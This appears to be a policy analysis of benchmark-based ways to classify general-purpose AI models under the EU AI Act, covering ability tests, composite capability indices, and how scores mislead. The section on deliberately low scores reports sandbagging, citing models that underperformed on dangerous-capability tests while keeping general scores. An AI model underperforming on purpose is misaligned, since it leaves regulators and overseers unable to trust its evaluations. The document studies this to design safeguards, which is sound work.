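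The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered this extrapolation too fragile and used actual pupils' results instead. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, it compared models with 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best models overtook pupils at about the 80th percentile in every group of abilities that could be compared. Existing school results would give the regulator an inexpensive reference point, but the regulator would have to decide whether performing like a good 14-year-old counts as competent.

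### Cost and later work on ADeLe

Running the test costs little compared with training a model. If a model writes 5,000 tokens per answer at $10 per million tokens, all 16,108 questions cost about $800. At the price Erben and colleagues cite, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000. A model that reasons at great length would cost more to test. Zhou and colleagues also produced a 6,179-question version that gives similar ability profiles, but they recommend the full set for final results. The human study would cost more than running the test, but the regulator could pay for it once and use the results for every model.

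Later results support the idea that ADeLe scores are informative about tasks outside the test. The researchers trained a predictor to estimate, from a question's demand levels, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On tasks new to the predictor, the ADeLe Team reports 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft's *ADeLe* puts accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for these models. That figure may be the 0.88 that the team reports for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks. If so, it overstates how well the method works on unfamiliar tasks.

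The team also examined 14 benchmarks to see whether they measure what their designers claimed. For each benchmark, it took all the abilities that were either claimed by the designers or measured by the questions, and calculated the share that were both claimed and measured. The highest share was 40%, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. A provider therefore can't show generality just by collecting good scores on benchmarks with different names.

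The current version of ADeLe has only text questions, so it can't score models that turn text into images or video. The Commission's criterion also covers these models, so evaluators would need to write equivalent tests for them.

It also has no questions rated above level 5. The Policy Lab found that at least one of the 21 models it examined had exceeded that level on every scale. Scores above 5, such as o1's average of 5.33, are therefore extrapolated from easier questions. This hardly matters for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because a model that scores above 5 would pass any sensible threshold, but it makes the scores less useful for comparing the most advanced models.

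### Why the Commission uses compute instead

The Commission probably knew about this proposal when it chose compute as its criterion. The outside experts worked with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025, and the Joint Research Centre confirms that their work informed the July 2025 guidelines.

But the Commission wanted a condition that small companies could check easily, and compute is one. To use the ability test, the Commission would first have to set the threshold, decide how to combine results across domains, specify which tools are allowed and choose the human reference group. Burden and colleagues left all of these open. A provider that wants to avoid the duties would benefit from a low score, so the Commission would also need to guard against deliberately poor answers.

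The test is more useful for the exceptions that the European Commission allows on both sides of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a 3.8-billion-parameter model just below the threshold. Its provider could run ADeLe and compare the result with Llama 3.2 3B's 2.35. A similar or higher score would be a good reason to treat the model as general-purpose. A provider claiming that a text model above the threshold lacks generality should submit the score for each domain, since an average could hide either a serious weakness or a wide range of strengths. It should also describe the tools and test conditions so that the AI Office can repeat the test.

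## Benchmarks that identify the most advanced models

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a test for systemic-risk classification has to compare models with one another. Article 51(1)(a) allows benchmarks for this but doesn't name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares that score with a reference model's.

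This is another external study for the Joint Research Centre. The researchers say that whether their method meets the legal standard in Article 51(1)(a) is outside the scope of their work.

### From four results to one score

The method has six steps:

1. Choose benchmarks that test different general abilities.
2. Run a wide range of models, from weak to strong, on all of them.
3. Standardise the results, so that benchmarks with different scales can be combined.
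4. Extract the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
5. Add up each model's weighted results.
6. Pick a reference model and use its score as the bar.

For the first step, the researchers suggest benchmarks that are widely accepted, publicly available, and not yet too easy for the best models. A benchmark should also cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Their worked example uses four:

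- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, usually with ten possible answers;
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes each;
- MATH-level-5: the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems;
- HumanEval: short programming tasks, in which the model writes a function and automatic tests check it.

They also recommend two benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. One is a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. The other is a light version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The worked example includes neither benchmark.

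To standardise a result, the regulator subtracts the benchmark's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' results vary. The 33 models in the example average 39% on GPQA-diamond, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. GPT-4o's 43.9% is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above average.

On a graph with MMLU-Pro on one axis, GPQA-diamond on the other and a dot for each model, the dots form a long, slanting cloud because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on the line is its score. The same method works with four benchmarks, where the cloud has four dimensions. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the score as general capability.

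The standardisation and the weights reduce to one formula. P, G, M and H are a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a number from 0 to 1:

score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The published score is 0.99 because the researchers used unrounded weights. The average score of the 33 models is 0, and a model with perfect results would score 4.90.

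GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because results on it varied least. After standardisation, MMLU-Pro has the most weight (26.4%), followed by GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 (25.1% each) and HumanEval (23.3%).

Because the weights are nearly equal, a plain average should give nearly the same ranking. Averaging the four published results puts the top 20 models in exactly the same order as the formula. The researchers offer a similar simplified version, where the regulator rescales each benchmark from 0 to 1 and then uses near-equal weights or sets its own. This version seems better suited to a legal test because a provider can follow it without knowing statistics.

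The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for about 25%. The benchmarks therefore largely measure the same thing, but a single score still leaves out almost a third of the variation between models.

The researchers call the example a proof of concept, and some of the data are clearly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, is listed with 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers estimated a few missing results, which may explain this figure. DeepSeek-R1 is near the bottom because its test run failed. These errors also affect other models' scores, because every entry influences the averages and weights. The Commission would have to recalculate the formula from clean data before applying it.

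### Screening out weaker models

Running every benchmark on an obviously weaker model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose doing the cheap ones first. The pass marks are illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, stop.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. If it scores below 40% and 45% respectively, stop.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the final score.

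A model that stops early is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities. Three models from the study show the possible outcomes:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Stops at step 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.2% | 34.3% | 36.8% | Not needed | Stops at step 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | Final score 1.11, above GPT-4o's 0.99 |

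Nineteen of the 33 models do not get past the first step. The second step does not make clear whether missing only one of the two minimum scores is enough to exclude a model, and a binding rule would have to specify this. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond but 45.2% on MATH-level-5, and Claude 3 Opus passed on GPQA-diamond but failed on MATH-level-5. The ambiguity does not affect the outcome for these two models, because their final scores of about 0.5 are below the final threshold.

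None of the models that stop early has a final score as high as GPT-4o's, so the screening makes no mistakes on this data. It could still miss a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a model specialised in mathematics and coding scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its final score would be 2.06, well above the threshold, but it would be screened out at the first step. The AI Office should therefore be able to ask for the full set of tests when it has other reasons to think a model is strong.

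### Robustness near the bar

The researchers changed the data in several ways and measured how much the ranking moved. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models stay in the same order. A value of 1 means no pair switched, and −1 means every pair did. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs switched.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
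|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random errors of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

(For errors of 10 points the study prints both 0.72 and 0.82. The higher value is probably the right one, because 0.72 doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs.)

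Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a legal classification depends on the few models close to the threshold, and Kendall's tau weights all pairs of models equally, including those far from the frontier. Mistral Large scored 0.94, 0.05 below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have put it ahead. Even the smallest random errors in the study, 2.5 points per benchmark, would put Mistral Large ahead about 40% of the time.

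### Choosing the reference model

The researchers leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk. They picked GPT-4o arbitrarily for February 2025 and thought that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July of that year. On their data, the choice has a large effect on the size of the class:

| Reference model | Score | Models at or above it |
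|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 |

With GPT-4o as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 is in the class and Llama 3.1 405B is not, the opposite of what the compute threshold gives.

The Act doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The plural rules out including only the best model, but including the ninth-best of 33 seems generous. A regulator could make the choice less arbitrary by looking for a gap in the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.78 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores 1.34. With a threshold halfway between them, at 1.56, random errors of 2.5 points per benchmark would put either model on the wrong side only about 4% of the time. This also fits the researchers' stated aim of separating the weakest of the most advanced models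 from the strongest of the rest. New models will often fill such a gap, though, so it is useful only until the next update.

### The research behind the method

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) developed the underlying approach for a different purpose, to predict how larger models would perform without paying to train them. It collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the results, and the first three for about 97%.

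They then compared the first component with training compute. Within each family, the relationship was close to a straight line:

capability score ≈ a × log(training compute) + b

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within a family, but a and b differ between families because some developers get more capability from their compute than others.

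Compute should therefore rank the models of one family correctly, but to compare models from different families the Commission would need test results.

Ruan and colleagues had cleaner data than Hobbhahn and colleagues, with less than 1% of results missing. They worked mainly with models that had only been pre-trained, but found similar results when they repeated the analysis on finished models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simple benchmarks, using only weaker models to fit the prediction. It would be risky for a regulator to rely on such predictions now instead of expensive agent benchmarks, because the result dates from 2024 and developers have since put much more effort into training models as agents.

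Researchers disagree about how many components explain the variation in models' benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation and another in which three factors explained 82%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension dominates a set of 39 benchmarks, and that much of the remaining variation reflects a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to the choice of models and to benchmark sets that cover too little.

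The objection applies to the European proposal too. "General capability" in the formula means whatever MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval have in common, and all four consist of short problems with checkable answers. A model could be unusually good at persuading people or planning a long project without scoring higher.

### How the four benchmarks have aged

Hobbhahn and colleagues published the study in October 2025, but its example data date from February of that year. By late 2026 the four benchmarks were of little use for comparing the leading models. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond as legacy evaluations, along with MATH-500, which comes from the same collection as MATH-level-5. According to VentureBeat, the company dropped MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index in version 4.0, released in January 2026. That September,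 Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA-diamond because it was saturated. HumanEval was already close to its ceiling in the original table, where OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97.0%.

The formula barely distinguishes between models with benchmark scores near 100%. A model with 95% on all four benchmarks would score 4.39 and a model with 97% would score 4.60, and random error could easily produce a difference that small. The formula can still help rule models out, because a model that does badly on these benchmarks in a properly run test is very unlikely to be among the most advanced models of 2026.

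Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. Applied literally, this rule would keep many useless benchmarks in the set. If 4% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 96% and the benchmark would never count as saturated. The researchers therefore let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for such errors. The regulator would need to do this often, or else drop a benchmark as soon as the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart.

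### What an update every six months involves

The researchers recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. On that schedule, the October 2025 version would have been due for its second review by October 2026.

Each time a benchmark changes, the regulator needs a new formula. It has to run old and new models on the new test, recalculate the averages and weights, and work out where the reference model now stands. It may be unable to run a closed model that the developer has withdrawn, so it should test likely reference models on new benchmarks while those models are still available.

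Six months may also be too long. Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its index in January 2026 and version 4.1, with harder agent tasks, in June. It changed the models that grade the answers in August, released the version without GPQA-diamond in September, and released version 5 on 27 October. The index now gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Only two of its nine benchmarks derive from the kind of exam that makes up half of the Joint Research Centre example.

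These revisions show why a threshold should be tied to a model's score instead of a fixed number. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 in early September, but the model scored 57 under version 5. With a fixed threshold of 60, it would have been in the systemic-risk class in September and out of it by the end of October, although OpenAI hadn't changed it.

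A new set of benchmarks can also affect some providers more than others. With the move to version 5, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. A provider whose model changes class because the benchmarks changed would have good reason to challenge the choice of benchmarks, so the Commission should publish its reasons for adding or removing each one.

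Newer benchmarks can be harder to fit into the proposal. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that providers can test their own models, although they also allow hidden tests. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, benchmarks with private questions or unpublished answers, which a provider can't run alone, carry 60% of the weight. Good replacements are also scarce. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the most advanced models.

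The legal procedure is also slow. If every update needed its own delegated act, the three-month veto period would take up half of each six-month cycle before the new benchmarks applied. It would be more practical to set the method and the rule for choosing the reference model in one delegated act and list the benchmarks in a separate document that the Commission can revise more quickly, if the law allows this.

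### How older models leave the class

As the frontier advances and the regulator raises the threshold, some models that once met it will fall below it. If the reference model changed from GPT-4o to o1-preview, seven of the nine models in the class would drop out, including GPT-4o itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this result, which follows from Article 3(64).

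The Act uses a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack remains just as dangerous when a competitor releases a better one. But an attacker who has access to the better model gains little from the old one, and a fixed standard would eventually put almost every new model in a class meant for the most advanced.

A lower benchmark score wouldn't automatically end a provider's duties, because the compute presumption or the model's reach could still keep it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider should submit the new score to the Commission as evidence and continue to comply in the meantime.

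### Combined capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around some of these difficulties because it doesn't require every model to take the same tests. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability value and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

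Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. The expected score is 12% for a model with a capability of 140, 50% for a model at 150, and 88% for a model at 160. Models at 170 and 174 have expected scores of 98% and 99%, so the benchmark is nearly saturated and can't separate them, though a harder one could.

Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the available results together. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models from the years between link them. The regulator could therefore retire a saturated benchmark without rerunning every old model on its replacement. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

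*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. When the index launched, models that scored five points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long, so this lead is substantial if the relationship still holds.

These scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, and a change to its statistical method moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same date.

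The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a probability for each possible value instead of a single best estimate. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents better uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the method's main benefits. Epoch AI now estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

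With such figures, the Commission would have to decide how sure it must be that a model is better than the reference model. If GPT-6 Astra were the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 would have a 28% chance of being better. It would fall outside the class if the Commission had to show that it was more likely than not better, but inside if a reasonable possibility was enough. The Act also includes models that "match" the most advanced ones, which supports a more inclusive rule when two models are this close.

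Saturated benchmarks can still cause problems because the S-shaped curve never reaches 100%. A perfect score would therefore imply unlimited capability, so the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower figure. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises the treatment of perfect scores. On the example benchmark above, 99% corresponds to a capability of about 173 and 99.9% to about 185. Other benchmarks limit the effect on the final index, but a regulator using this method would have to choose the replacement value in advance.

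The Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's index rank the same model first, although they use different methods and sets of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. When two indices place a model near the top, the Commission has much better evidence than one benchmark could provide.

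Developers are also calculating such measures. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 includes an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Asking the largest providers for a combined score would therefore add little to their work, although the AI Office would need the individual results to check the score.

A model that ranks high on an index isn't necessarily good at every job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This doesn't rule out using the index for classification, because the Act compares models with each other, not with employees.

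Uneven abilities are a bigger problem. In Lee's comparison, Astra had a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 and a record mathematics score of 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Article 3(64) doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leaders overall or in one important area. This could decide whether a specialised model qualifies, since such a model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field, as Epoch AI warns. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes benchmarks that its general index leaves out. The Commission should ask for similar scores in the areas where it fears serious harm, and treat a leading result in one of them as a reason to examine the model even if its overall score is below the threshold.

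## Why benchmark scores can mislead, and what guards against it

A benchmark score can understate a model's ability if the test fails to bring it out, or overstate it if the model saw the answers in training. Anyone who classifies models by their scores has to check for both errors.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with AI benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and sorts the problems into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. The researchers work at the Joint Research Centre but give only their own views. One study they cite found that published scores are hard to check because only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

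### Scores that are too low because the test went wrong

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and running conditions an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues' data include a clear example of failed elicitation. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st of their 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, ranked fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer, and the researchers call its elicitation "broken".

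The low scores alone were reason to suspect faulty test runs. R1 got 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, got 1.5% on GPQA-diamond and 3% on MMLU-Pro but 81% on HumanEval. A model that programs this well should at least match the guessing rate, so its test run was probably faulty too. R1 would have failed the first step of the study's own screening procedure, because its 50% on MMLU-Pro is below the minimum of 65%.

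Counting empty answers is a more general check. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a reasoning model limited to 1,536 tokens returned nothing for 36% to 50% of questions, depending on the prompt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the share fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

Giving every model the same token limit doesn't make the test fair. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared six models on mathematics. Without a tight limit, Gemini-3-Flash used an average of about 4,800 tokens per answer and Qwen-3.6-Plus about 18,100. A cap of 8,000 would probably cut off far more of Qwen's answers than Gemini's. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell substantially under tighter limits, and much faster for some models than for others.

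In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token limits than usual. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
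| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. Still, a gain of more than 10 points could easily move a model across a classification threshold.

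The models could also submit several answers, and the researchers generally counted a task as solved if any answer was right. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct. A programming model can get this feedback from a tool that tests its code, but exam questions rarely come with such a tool, so the 25-point gain overstates what the model could do for a user.

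The newer models usually got further with large limits, so a test with a small limit may understate a new model's lead over an older reference model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of limits and comparing models at the same limits.

Help in the prompt can matter just as much. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), adding visual aids to picture puzzles raised three models' scores by 24 to 34 points. One of the three used fewer than about 4,000 tokens per puzzle, so the gain didn't require long reasoning.

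The usual remedy is a fixed procedure. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify that models should write out their reasoning and get no worked examples, and that results on three of their four example benchmarks should be averaged over three runs. For agent benchmarks, they suggest giving the model a command line, Python and a code-editing tool. But the procedure sets no token limit, even though that setting ruined R1's result. The Commission should add one, and ask for a second result at a higher limit to show whether the score is still rising.

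Scoring software can also be wrong. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used testing program gave the official solutions to the MATH benchmark a score of only about 70%. The researchers worked with the program's developers to correct the error in August 2025. An evaluator can catch such errors by running the official answers through the scoring program before testing any model.

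### Leaked test questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that Codeforces, a programming competition site, had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Another study they cite found that only nine of 30 models came with a report on overlap between training and test data.

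In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much a leak can change a score. Singh created 2,048 families of new programming and database tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a secret fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks, so for every task Singh could compare a version that had seen the secret with one that hadn't. Seeing the secret raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task.

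This is good evidence that leaks cause higher scores, but a regulator can't subtract these figures from a real result, because Singh's models could only guess without the secret, whereas a capable model can solve many benchmark questions without a leak.

Recent models show signs of the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 software tasks before and after slight changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, which would explain part of the drop. But the paper also reports that models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input, which is much more direct evidence of a leak.

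MMLU-Pro, the first test in the Joint Research Centre proposal, may also have leaked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could guess a missing answer option. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed it more often for existing benchmarks, including part of MMLU-Pro, than for newly written questions.

Researchers often reword benchmark questions to check whether a model saw them in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording 100 MMLU questions lowered six models' scores by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 points on the questions about law and ethics. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately trained small models on copies of the MATH test. About 100 copies raised scores dramatically, but the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems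 or changed the numbers.

In Singh's experiment, however, most of the advantage remained when the questions were reworded. This is probably because Schaeffer's models had memorised solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned a fact that helped however the question was phrased. A model that passes a rewording test may therefore still have benefited from a leak.

Leaks distort scores more when the benchmark itself has faults. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, one of the two agent benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend in the proposal the Joint Research Centre had published four months earlier. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its explanation, examines the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. It reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, which means at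 least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to pass, because they knew details that the task descriptions left out.

**Hidden test sets.** The best protection is to keep some test questions secret. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, has a public part, an unpublished part for the official ranking, and a reserve of 672 questions in case the unpublished part leaks. The rankings of 13 models were almost identical on the public and unpublished parts. If a new model does much better on the public part, it has probably been trained on those questions.

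A benchmark can stay reliable after its questions are published. In *GIM* (2026), ability estimates from public and private questions had a correlation of 0.97 across 47 model configurations. A regulator could therefore accept public results provisionally and check them with private questions.

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes a tension between keeping test questions hidden and letting others reproduce the results. Also, when the AI Office sends hidden questions to a model on the provider's servers, the provider can see them, so the Office would need a reserve or a steady supply of new questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) generates questions from the research papers published in each six-month period, which would suit the proposed six-monthly updates.

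A provider can also inflate a score without any leak by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. An audit cited in *NitiBench+* found that providers did this with dozens of private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

### Deliberately low scores

Developers usually want high scores, which attract customers, but a low score could help a provider avoid the AI Act's extra duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". The concern is realistic, since Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored low on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on general tests.

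A fixed test procedure gives providers less room to choose conditions that lower a model's score, although Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that agent tests are harder to control than question-and-answer tests. They would also ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to expose violations. They expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, because customers would assume the model is weak. If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result should count.

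Reputation is a weak safeguard near a threshold, because losing a few points would hardly put customers off. A provider could also advertise one score and submit another, so the AI Office should compare submissions with the provider's marketing and with independent tests. Whistleblowers can reveal things that no test would, but a regulator can't count on one coming forward.

The strongest safeguard is for the regulator to run its own test, which the Act gives the Commission the power to do. But repeating the provider's stated method isn't enough, because if that method sets too low a token limit, the regulator will get the same poor result, as it would have with DeepSeek-R1. The regulator should be free to improve the test conditions, apply them to the reference model too, and use the new results. It then wouldn't matter whether the provider's low score was deliberate or a mistake.

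### Do general benchmarks measure the risks in the Act?

Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was recognising chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the images that showed drains were removed.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that can contribute to these risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover these lists.

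They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label what each question tested. They checked its labels against experts' labels on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count towards both. Only 31 questions in the whole collection tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested CBRN capabilities and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

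The researchers also estimated how many questions covered each of the four risks. They linked 88.2% to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN threats, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. The 88.2% figure is far too high, because it largely reflects ordinary knowledge questions that the researchers count as tests of hallucination. The collection is also less representative than its size suggests, because MMLU's 115,700 questions appear to include about 100,000 that its developers provided for training, not testing.

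These flaws don't affect the main finding that the six benchmarks barely cover the most dangerous capabilities. But the study left out coding benchmarks and the specialised tests that some developers commission privately, so it doesn't show that nobody tests for these capabilities.

The gap is more serious for assessing risks than for classifying models, because a general benchmark can help compare models even if it contains no questions about weapons. Eriksson and colleagues also cite evidence that results on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, but a low general score still can't prove that a model is harmless.

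Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre, that a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. Vanschoren, who also worked on the proposal with Hobbhahn, would therefore classify models by both capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms.

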